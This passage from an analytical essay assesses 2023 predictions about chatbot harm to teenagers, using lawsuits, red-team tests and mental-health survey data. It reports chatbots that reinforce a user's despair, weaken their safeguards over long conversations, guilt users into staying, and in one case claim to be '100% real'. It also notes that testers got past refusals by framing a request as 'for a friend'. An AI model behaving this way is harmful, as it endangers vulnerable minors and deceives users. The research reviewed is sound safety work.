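| Boy in the Texas suit | 17 | Character.AI | Injury, after he downloaded the app in 2023 | December 2024 | Up to 2 years |
| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | Character.AI | Death, February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months |
| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT | Death, April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
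| American boy | 17 | ChatGPT | Death, June 2025 | November 2025 | 5 months |
| Emma Doe | 13 | Gemini | Crisis, March 2026 | November 2026 | 8 months |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | Death, April 2026 | October 2026 | 6 months |

Peralta's death shows how much a lag can distort a score. Suppose that in March 2023 someone gave a 70% chance that a minor would die that year in a case later linked to a chatbot. A scorer checking in December 2024 would have known about Setzer, who died in 2024, but not about Peralta, and would have marked the forecast false, with a poor Brier score of 0.49. Nine months later, the scorer would have marked the same forecast true, with a score of 0.09.

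Scoring forecasts by the date of the first public report avoids such reversals, but it permanently marks a forecast of a linked death "in 2023" as false, even though the girl died that year. A forecaster who cares about the deaths themselves should allow at least two more years before anyone scores the forecast.

The lags appear to be getting shorter. Part of this change may be real, because parents have now heard of such cases and know to look at a child's chatbot history. But part of it appears only because the table cannot yet include recent deaths with long lags. A death from April 2026 could appear in the table by December 2026 only if its lag was under eight months. If some of that spring's deaths have lags as long as Peralta's, they will not become public until early 2028. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are therefore incomplete by an unknown amount.

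The number of suits also depends on lawyers' efforts to find and bring cases. The EdTech Law Center's page on the Gemini case invites parents whose child "has been hurt because of their school computer" to fill in a form. Tech Justice Law, working with other firms, had brought a dozen suits against OpenAI before October 2026. Such work may uncover injuries that would have stayed hidden, but it means a rise in lawsuits doesn't measure a rise in harm.

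### Two verdicts

No surviving prediction from 2022 or 2023 specifically forecast that a minor's death would be linked to a chatbot. The natural test is whether such a link would be made publicly by December 2026, and that test was met in October 2024.

How much that shows depends on the grade of causal link. All five deaths reach the first grade, because the teenagers used the chatbot beforehand, and the second, words on record, because the families describe or quote replies that bear on the death. The evidence for the second grade is strongest in Raine's case, where OpenAI itself relies on the transcripts, and weakest in Habib's, where the public account comes mostly from his lawyers. On the public evidence, none of the five clearly reaches the third grade, expert judgement, and in that respect they are weaker than the Belgian case. None has a formal finding. The injuries to the Texas boy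 and to Emma Doe also reach only the second grade.

There were five publicly known deaths in about two and a half years. Even if chatbots had no effect, far more deaths than that would be expected among teenagers who confide in them, so the count can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk.

Marcus's other prediction, that there would be perhaps hundreds or thousands more incidents, has not yet been borne out. Deaths publicly linked to chatbots, across all ages, appear to number in the dozens. Reporting lags make that an undercount, but the total would reach the hundreds only if a very large number of deaths were still unreported.

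Marcus correctly predicted that product liability suits would come only after the harm. Garcia sued eight months after her son's death and about two years after Character.AI opened to the public, and every later family also sued after an alleged injury. But this prediction was nearly certain to succeed, because American courts generally require a plaintiff to show an injury, so he deserves little credit for foresight on this point. A parent who had sued Snap in March 2023 over what My AI told Raskin's fictional girl would probably have lost at once. Marcus was also right that this would leave a gap in protection, since no American family's lawsuit protected the teenagers using these products for the first two years.

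## How the harm happened, compared with what was expected

In March 2023, My AI gave the two test accounts dangerous advice within minutes, on matters such as deceiving parents and hiding alcohol. The later lawsuits mostly allege a slower harm, in which a chatbot became a teenager's confidant over weeks or months, agreed with the teenager's despair and drew them away from their family.

Later testers could still quickly get bad advice from chatbots. But hardly anyone in 2023 explained how a chatbot that behaved well at first might behave badly after months of use.

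### Agreement that builds up

Hamlet, the New York psychologist, came closest with her warning that repeated conversations could reinforce a teenager's unhappy beliefs.

This is plausible because the model bases each reply on the recent conversation, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. Suppose a boy writes that nobody would miss him, and a sycophantic chatbot answers that his feelings make sense. Both sides of the conversation now seem to accept his view, so the next reply is more likely to agree than to object. The boy also gets sympathy each time he writes something bleaker, which gives him a reason to keep writing such things. Someone who read any one of these replies alone might find nothing wrong with it.

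*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) is a research review written for Crisis Text Line, an American service that counsels people by text message. In one experiment it describes, chatbots rated possible replies to a suicidal patient and overrated those that sounded warm, even when specialists judged them clinically wrong. Another study found that unsafe content increased as conversations went on.

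The best evidence about teenagers comes from Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*. They had an AI program play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager accept the limit in one copy and use emotional pressure to keep asking in another. When the chatbots had no instructions mentioning the user's age, failure rates over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse were 10 to 12 percentage points higher under pressure, and more than 80% of the chatbots did worse. The copies were identical up to the teenager's reply, so the pressure probably caused the difference.

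Hamlet was therefore largely right about how chatbots would behave. These experiments can't test the other half of her prediction, that the teenager would end up feeling that they were worth less.

### Safeguards that weaken

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. The separate program OpenAI used to block dangerous replies also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

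OpenAI did not say why long conversations had this effect. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the Senate in September 2025 that the growing conversation pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). That could well happen to written instructions in a chatbot that reads only its most recent messages. It explains less about habits learned in training, which are part of the model and can't drop out of its memory. Those habits more likely fail because hundreds of messages in one mood give the model a strong pattern to continue, which outweighs the training.

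The 2023 tests were too short to find this weakness. A tester who stopped after ten messages might have seen ChatGPT recommend a helpline and marked it safe.

OpenAI has since reported large improvements. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions on a scale where 1 is best. The score for handling emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for mental health from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI did not have either test when it launched the August version.

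The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that the updated model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Then, in May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The two figures must come from different tests, because a score above 95% can't rise by half. The second test used deliberately hard cases. OpenAI still called the problem a "difficult, long-term challenge".

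### Memory between conversations

In 2023, chatbots' poor memory limited how much they could seem like friends. Leventov expected companion chatbots to gain long memories, and memory did become an important part of users' relationships with them.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. When a chatbot remembered earlier conversations, users could feel that they shared a past with it. Some felt guilt, obligation or grief over a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. This supports Hamlet's view that a label saying "AI" would do little to protect a teenager. However, the researchers could not verify anyone's age. They also searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the posts can't show how common these feelings are.

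Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can also return to a dangerous subject. Torney told the Senate that Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp, had brought up suicide plans again in later conversations without prompting from the tester.

A chatbot that forgets earlier conversations is also dangerous. If a girl mentions suicide on Monday and asks a related question in a new chat on Thursday, the question may seem harmless on its own. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond safely in such cases. By May 2026 it had added short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's own tests, the notes improved safe responses across separate conversations about suicide and self-harm by 39%.

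### Characters that stay in role

A model playing a character produces what that character would plausibly say, and a jealous boyfriend in a romance story doesn't normally recommend a counsellor. To respond safely to a user in danger, the chatbot has to stop the role-play that the company sells.

Morgan Sung, who hosts a podcast for the Californian broadcaster KQED, and her sister tried out Character.AI by role-playing with a werewolf character. The character at first refused to let them drive after taking drugs but gave in after more role-play. A notice with links to help appeared only after an explicit statement about suicide. When the sisters stopped replying, the character sent several more messages to draw them back.

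The programme also described a test by Common Sense Media and Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford University. Testers posing as 14-year-olds talked to Character.AI, Replika and a similar app called Nomi. When one tester pointed out the on-screen notice that the character was an AI, the character called the notice a legal statement and claimed to be "100% real". Leventov had expected companions to avoid reminding users that they were AI, but this one explicitly denied it, which makes an on-screen notice much less useful.

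Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, measured how much harmful behaviour varied between chatbots. The team, mostly from Singapore's media regulator, had an AI program play six invented people in a suicidal crisis, two of them teenagers, in 960 conversations with the public versions of six chatbots. Another AI model counted harmful behaviours, such as minimising the danger or discouraging contact with other people. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose assistants.

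Product type didn't fully explain the differences between chatbots. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose assistant, averaged 12.0 harmful behaviours, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Even those two showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. The AI judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured GPT-5.5, but it gave its best marks to a competitor's chatbot.

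### Chatbots that discourage goodbyes

Harris and Raskin predicted a "race to intimacy" among chatbot companies. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for signs of this at the moment a user tries to leave.

They tested six companion apps. An AI program held 200 conversations with each app, saying goodbye after four exchanges and recording the reply. Two people checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or ignoring the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. PolyBuzz had the highest share at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, had none. Its maker promotes it for wellbeing and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal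 form. The result fits Harris and Raskin's argument about incentives, though Flourish is only one app.

The researchers also tested whether the tactics work by asking 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed out of curiosity or, with the more forceful tactics, to answer back in anger, not because they were enjoying the chat.

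A further experiment partly supported Sotala's expectation that users would leave manipulative chatbots. People who received the manipulative farewells were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. But all the participants were adults, and each had only one short conversation. A lonely 14-year-old who has talked to the same character for months may find it harder to leave.

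The study doesn't show that companies wrote these lines deliberately. A model trained on fiction could have learned them from the many scenes in which someone begs a lover not to go. Still, a company that earns money from longer conversations has little reason to remove them. The Decoder mentions a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. Seven months later, OpenAI said that holding people's attention was not its goal.

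### The test accounts of 2025 and 2026

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran the best-known successor to the tests of 2023. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds, one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. ChatGPT gave each account harmful advice within the session, the earliest after two minutes. When it refused, testers often got an answer by saying the question was for a friend or a presentation. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the Associated Press read more than three hours of these conversations. ChatGPT typically gave a warning, followed by detailed, personalised advice.

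CCDH then sent its 60 prompts to the model 20 times each through OpenAI's developer interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. This widely quoted figure therefore does not come from the teenagers' accounts. OpenAI says it gives stronger protection to users it knows are minors, but a child who has entered a false birth date would not get it.

Two groups later repeated the exercise on newer models. CCDH compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, according to Futurism, a technology news site. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran 30 CCDH prompts 100 times each on three versions of GPT-5.

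| Who ran the prompts | Model | Responses | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | GPT-4o | 120 | 43% |
| CCDH | GPT-5 | 120 | 53% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | GPT-5 | 2,999 | 20% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 3,000 | 52% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 3,000 | 43% |

With only 120 responses from each model, the gap that CCDH presented as evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o could easily be chance. The two groups' results for GPT-5 are also far apart, at 53% and 20%. The groups may have used different settings or judged the replies differently, and either could matter more than the choice of model. The second group's results are more comparable with each other, and they show the two later versions doing worse than the first, so newer models were not reliably safer.

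*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general-purpose assistants. In each conversation, a doctor posed as a teenager who had suicidal thoughts, had been sexually assaulted or had a substance problem. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83% of the assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'. The assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, and the companions did so in 11%.

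In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers who proposed harmful ideas. According to Zuromski and colleagues, 30% of the chatbots supported a girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity". Common Sense Media and Brainstorm also tested Meta AI with teenage accounts in 2025. Torney said only about one in five conversations that clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm led to an appropriate crisis response.

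Mock and colleagues' 2026 test is much larger and covers missed warning signs as well as harmful advice. Chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks that applied. When the hidden instructions gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first, the failure rate fell to 24.9%. The failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and the failure rate for self-harm stayed near 75%.

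These results favour Harris's prediction about repairs, even on the stricter reading. In simulated conversations, bad replies remained common after more than three years of repairs.

### What the tests say about ordinary use

A harmful reply in a test proves that the product can produce one. Giving several products the same prompts can also show which is safer. Neither kind of test shows how often real teenagers get harmful replies.

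The choice of prompts can greatly change a failure rate. Stamatis and colleagues also gave the three GPT-5 versions a set of blunt, plainly dangerous requests, and all three responded safely every time. The same models had given harmful answers to between 20% and 52% of CCDH's prompts. If one ordinary conversation in a thousand contained a prompt like CCDH's, even a 53% failure rate would produce a harmful reply in only about one conversation in 1,900. Nobody outside the companies knows what proportion of conversations actually contain such prompts.

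Stamatis and colleagues made a rare comparison between test results and real use, but most of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, the mental health chatbot they studied. Ash gave harmful answers to 6% of CCDH's prompts. The researchers also used an AI judge to screen 20,000 real conversations with Ash, and clinicians reviewed the flagged ones that the app's own detector had missed. They found three in which a user had mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. This suggests that chatbots fail less often in everyday use than in tests with difficult prompts. However, the two figures measure different things, three is a minimum because the AI judge may have missed cases, and a general-purpose assistant may do worse than an app built for mental health support.

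There is even less evidence for minors. Zuromski and colleagues found that no evaluation had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, and that most had used single messages written by researchers. Newer tests use longer conversations, but an AI program plays the teenager, so the tests can't show whether a real teenager would have believed the chatbot, laughed at it or closed the app.

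### Romance and sexual role-play

Leventov's fear of chatbot romance was a separate prediction. It was about what young men would freely choose, whereas the complaints about minors mostly concern what the products said or did to them.

Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) notes that hundreds of Replika users had reported unsolicited sexual advances. Namvarpour and colleagues also found posts about characters that drifted into romantic or sexual role-play against the user's wishes. Two of the families who sued Character.AI alleged sexual content or grooming.

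In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025). A company can blame a bad reply to a test account on a failed filter, but Meta had written this permission into its rules. The rules don't show how many children had such conversations. A month later, Torney told the Senate that Meta AI still failed to recognise obvious signs that a teacher was grooming a fictional 14-year-old.

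Leventov was right that companies would sell romantic chatbots, and his proposed minimum age of 30 would have excluded minors. But he did not predict that a large company's rules would permit romantic talk with children. The Italian regulator that stopped Replika deserves more credit for identifying children as the people at risk.

Adults may also focus on sexual content more than its share of teenagers' use justifies. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared 139 Reddit posts from parenting forums with 1,489 from forums for teenagers. Sexual or age-inappropriate content came up as a risk in 47% of the parents' posts and 6% of the teenagers'. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents'. The researchers suggest that a sexual message stands out when a parent reads a chat, while a complaint about a friend looks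 like any other conversation. Teenagers may also be too embarrassed to mention sexual content, even anonymously.

### The products people feared

In 2023 the alarm was mainly about Snapchat's My AI and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and suggested that he leave his wife. But the five publicly known deaths of minors that are the subject of lawsuits involve Character.AI and ChatGPT.

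One explanation is that forecasters focused on products teenagers already used. This fits Snapchat, where My AI reached teenagers quickly, but not Bing, which became notorious because of a conversation with an adult journalist. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT, which many teenagers already used, drew less concern about confiding. Senator Bennet wrote to five companies, including OpenAI but not Character.AI. Juliana Peralta died that November after, her parents allege, confiding in a character on the Character.AI app. Few commentators were watching Character.AI when the harm that families later alleged was taking place.

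My AI may also have become safer because of the criticism. If the age settings and parental tools that Snap announced in 2023 worked, the warnings may have prevented some of the harm they described. But there is little public evidence of how My AI's replies changed. Safeguards alone also seem too weak an explanation, because three of the five deaths involve ChatGPT, even though OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions.

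Differences in use probably matter more. My AI gave short answers, and its average user had sent only about 67 messages by June 2023, while the girl in the North Carolina suit allegedly exchanged thousands a month with Gemini. Chatbots become more agreeable and their safeguards weaken only over long conversations, which were less likely with My AI.

ChatGPT also became far more popular than My AI among American teenagers, so more deaths would be linked to it by chance alone. Popularity is a weaker explanation for Character.AI, which had fewer users than ChatGPT but is linked to two of the five deaths. Its characters are built for long role-play, and companion apps have done much worse than most general-purpose assistants in tests. But two deaths are too few to show that its users were at greater risk.

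## Dependence, loneliness and depression among young users

Several predictions from 2023 were about ordinary teenage users, most of whom never appear in a lawsuit. Hamlet thought that repeated conversations could gradually lower a teenager's sense of worth. Sotala expected chatbots to exist alongside human relationships, while Leventov expected them to replace some of those relationships. Haidt and Schmidt predicted that AI would speed up a rise in mental illness among teenagers in general.

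Young people who turn to chatbots for comfort are, on average, lonelier and more distressed than those who don't. It is much less clear that the chatbots caused this. Haidt and Schmidt's prediction held up poorly, because the mental health of American teenagers improved between 2021 and 2025, while chatbots were spreading.

### Which came first

People who take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't, mainly because headaches lead people to take them. Researchers call this reverse causation, where what looks like the effect is really the cause. But taking painkillers too often can also cause headaches, so the causation can run both ways.

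Research on chatbots also has trouble separating cause from effect. A boy who is already lonely has more reason than his classmates to talk to a chatbot. If he reports loneliness in a survey, his answer doesn't show whether the chatbot made him lonelier, eased his loneliness a little or made no difference. Bullying or trouble at home could also explain both his loneliness and his chatbot use.

Researchers can question the same people several times to see which change comes first. This helps, but it doesn't prove that the first change caused the second. A girl whose parents are separating might start confiding in a chatbot in March and become depressed in May, both because of the separation. A better method is to assign people at random to different kinds of chatbot, or to none, so that the groups are similar at the start. Nearly all the experiments of this kind described below used adults.

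### Studies of minors

*uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, from the University of Ottawa, describes the largest study, which anonymously surveyed 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 from four school boards in Ontario, Canada, between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. By the study's criteria, 57.7% of these pupils had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the rest. Those who had asked a chatbot were also lonelier and less convinced that they mattered to other people.

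The two percentages imply that about 35% of all the pupils met the criteria. That is more than twice the share of American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in 2025, so the criteria must cover much more than severe depression.

Pupils who confided in chatbots were about twice as likely as other pupils to have serious emotional problems, but the difference shrank to 26% when the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, whether pupils felt they mattered, and their use of AI for schoolwork.

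Because that adjustment compares only equally lonely pupils, it hides part of the harm if confiding in a chatbot makes pupils lonelier and loneliness makes them ill. But anything the questionnaire missed could account for the remaining 26%. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the statistical analysis, said the results did not mean that AI was causing the pupils' struggles, and suggested treating this kind of use as a sign that a young person may need more human support.

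Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026) summarises a survey with similar findings by the Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity. American middle and high school pupils who turned to AI for companionship, or while they were struggling, reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression than other pupils, and less resilience. Here too, the researchers cautioned that struggling children may simply be more likely to use a chatbot.

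Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, ran an experiment with 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward. Parents and children read two short conversations rather than talking to a live chatbot. In both, a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

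In one conversation the chatbot was warm and personal, telling the pupil "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other it was kind but factual, and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings. Both chatbots encouraged the pupil to speak to the group again.

Of the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the factual one. Parents were more cautious, but 53% also preferred the warm one for their child. On a five-point scale, the children rated their emotional closeness at 3.62 for the warm chatbot and 2.83 for the factual one. They also trusted the warm one slightly more. Their helpfulness ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

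The children who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with their families and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the factual one. Their anxiety scores averaged 51.3, against 44.9, on a scale where the typical child scores 50. Depression did not differ significantly. Only about 35 children chose the factual chatbot, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

Reading two short conversations can't have damaged anyone's family life, so the result supports the idea that unhappy children are drawn to warm chatbots. Earlier chatbot use might have affected both the children's unhappiness and their preference for warm chatbots, since 58% had tried a companion app. But when Kim and colleagues allowed for earlier use, the differences in anxiety and family relationships remained.

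The experiment also qualifies Hamlet's doubt about labels. Children do seem to feel less close to a chatbot that reminds them what it is and speaks accordingly. But the factual chatbot also had a cooler tone, so the reminder may account for only part of the effect. If only one company adopted this style, it would be offering children a chatbot that few of them prefer, which is the commercial pressure Harris and Raskin had described.

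### Studies of adults

In the best-known experiment on dependence, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks in 2025 (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

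People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people. Newspapers widely reported this result, but it is a correlation. The researchers assigned how people talked to the chatbot but let them decide how long to talk, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

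People randomly assigned to discuss personal subjects with the chatbot ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but they tended to depend on it less. Dependence was highest among heavy users who discussed impersonal subjects. This goes against the common assumption that people come to need a chatbot because they confide in it.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a longer period, twelve months. They tested whether chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not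 significantly predict a loss of connection.

This study contains evidence for both reverse causation and harm, but the evidence for harm depends on which measure one trusts. The answer to a single question can change after a bad week. The broader measure is more stable and therefore more reliable, but it may also be slower to reflect a real change. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns instead of testing one firm prediction, and they urge caution.

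A third group of researchers studied Character.AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes their survey of 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a platform that admits only adults. At first sight, people who used the app more intensely reported higher wellbeing. But heavy users with few friends or relatives to confide in reported lower wellbeing, especially if they had come to the app mainly for companionship. So did people more willing to share sensitive information with their chatbots.

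The title goes further than this evidence. The survey found a correlation with wellbeing, and one would expect people with few friends and low spirits to seek a companion. The study's most useful result may be about how surveys measure companionship. Just under 12% of the users named companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet slightly more than half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In more than 80% of the donated chats, users sought emotional or social support. If teenagers are similar, surveys that ask for their main reason for using chatbots will miss much of the confiding they do.

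Researchers can only guess how far results from adults apply to a 14-year-old. Teenagers care more about what their peers think and have less experience of relationships, which could make them more vulnerable. But they usually live with their families and see classmates every day, unlike many lonely adults.

### Evidence that chatbots help

In McBain's first survey, 92.7% of the people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for advice about low moods called the advice somewhat or very helpful. This is a good reason to doubt that most such conversations go badly. But these ratings measure satisfaction, and a sycophantic chatbot can satisfy a user while giving poor advice.

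The most striking claim of benefit concerns suicide. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than typical, and about 30 of them (3%) said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

It would be inconsistent to dismiss these 30 accounts as anecdotes while treating the families' allegations about five deaths as proof, or the reverse. Students who believe that Replika saved them may be right, and so may parents who believe that a chatbot caused their child's death, but no one knows what would have happened otherwise. The survey also had no comparison group and could not reach people who had given up on Replika or had died.

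The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that specialists designed as treatment. In a 2017 trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave 70 people aged 18 to 28 either Woebot for two weeks or an e-book about depression. Woebot, made by a company Darcy had founded, offered mostly scripted advice. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Woebot group, but symptoms of anxiety did not.

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a newer kind of chatbot, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, more than in the waiting-list group.

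A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting no treatment. The researchers also monitored Therabot's messages and could step in, which nobody does for teenagers talking to Character.AI. These trials therefore show that a carefully supervised chatbot can help adults, but they provide little evidence about the products most teenagers use.

For many teenagers, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help. According to SAMHSA, 57.7% of American teenagers with a major depressive episode received mental health treatment in 2025, and about 1.6 million did not. Even a mediocre chatbot could do some good among them if it was safe. Ginder made a similar argument in 2023, citing the shortage of mental health workers.

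### Hamlet, Sotala and Leventov

The Ontario survey comes close to measuring what Hamlet worried about, because it included a question about whether pupils felt that they mattered. Those who confided in chatbots felt that they mattered less. But Hamlet predicted a decline over repeated conversations, and this half of the prediction remains unproven because each pupil took the survey only once.

Sotala's prediction held up somewhat better than Leventov's among adults. Folk and Dunn found no loss of social connection over a year on their broader measure, as they should have if companions usually replaced human relationships. Sotala's mistake may have been to generalise from people like the man who said Replika had saved his marriage. The Stanford results are less encouraging for people with few friends, who are the people Leventov had in mind. None of the studies measured whether anyone stopped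 dating.

Sultan's prediction that an AI might become the main relationship in some people's lives was too easy to get right, because among many millions of people some will always fit that description.

### American teenagers since 2021

Haidt and Schmidt (2023) made a much bolder claim in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*. In Haidt's summary, AI would accelerate an existing epidemic of mental illness. The natural test of this claim is whether teenagers' mental health got worse.

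The main source is a yearly government survey run by SAMHSA. It defines a major depressive episode as at least two weeks of feeling depressed or losing interest in things for most of nearly every day, along with other problems such as poor sleep or low self-worth. SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) explains that the survey relies on what teenagers report and leaves out those living in mental health institutions, so it may miss some of the most seriously ill.

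The table combines its results with those of two other sources, a survey of high school pupils and hospital records.

| Measure | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive episode in the past year, ages 12–17 | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, ages 12–17 | 12.9% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Persistent sadness or hopelessness, high school pupils | 42% | No survey | 33% |
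| Seriously considered suicide, high school pupils | 22% | No survey | 14% |
| Suspected suicide attempts per 10,000 emergency department visits, ages 12–17 | 99.6 | 73.3 | 78.9 |

Every measure was better in 2025 than in 2021. The timing also fits poorly with Haidt and Schmidt's prediction. SAMHSA reports that an average of 11.9% of teenagers had serious thoughts of suicide from 2022 to 2024. The figure for 2024 alone was 10.1%, so the average for the two earlier years must have been about 12.8%, almost the same as in 2021. Nearly all the improvement therefore came in 2024, after ChatGPT and My AI had become common.

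CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026), from the American public health agency, reports a similar pattern in the high school survey. The share of students reporting persistent sadness fell by only two percentage points between 2021 and 2023, but seven more by 2025. Among girls it was 43% in 2025, compared with the 57% for 2021 that Senator Bennet had quoted in his letter.

Critics of this survey have complained about what the CDC left out, as Wise (2026) reports in *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing*. A seven-point fall in two years is also large enough that it may reflect a change in the survey. But SAMHSA's separate survey found a similar proportional fall over the whole period.

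### The pandemic and the last year

The fall from the 2021 peak might only be recovery from a very bad year, after schools had closed and teenagers had been cut off from their friends. SAMHSA's survey is poorly suited to testing this, because changes in its method mean the 2020 results can't be compared with those of any other year, according to Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts*.

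The high school survey goes back further, to before the pandemic and ChatGPT. In 2019, 37% of pupils reported persistent sadness, 19% had seriously considered suicide and 9% had attempted it. By 2025 the figures were 33%, 14% and 6%. On these measures at least, the improvement was more than a recovery from the pandemic.

Persistent sadness was still more common among teenagers in 2025 than in 2015, when 30% reported it. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) therefore lists this measure as better over two years but worse over ten. The whole ten-year increase happened before chatbots arrived.

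The improvement may have stopped in 2025. In SAMHSA's survey, depression fell by 0.3 percentage points that year and serious thoughts of suicide rose by 0.2 points. Both changes could be due to chance, since the published margins for the three-year averages suggest that a single year's figure could be off by about one point either way.

The hospital records are a little more worrying. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues found in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that the share of teenagers' emergency visits that were for suspected suicide attempts rose by nearly 8% from 2024 to 2025. But most of this increase came from a fall in visits for other reasons. The average number of visits for suspected attempts rose by only about 2%, from 3,225 a month to 3,295.

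This could be noise or the start of a rise. More young people seem to have been asking chatbots for mental health advice that year, so it would be wrong to ignore the change, but one year is not enough to attribute it to chatbots.

### Deaths by suicide

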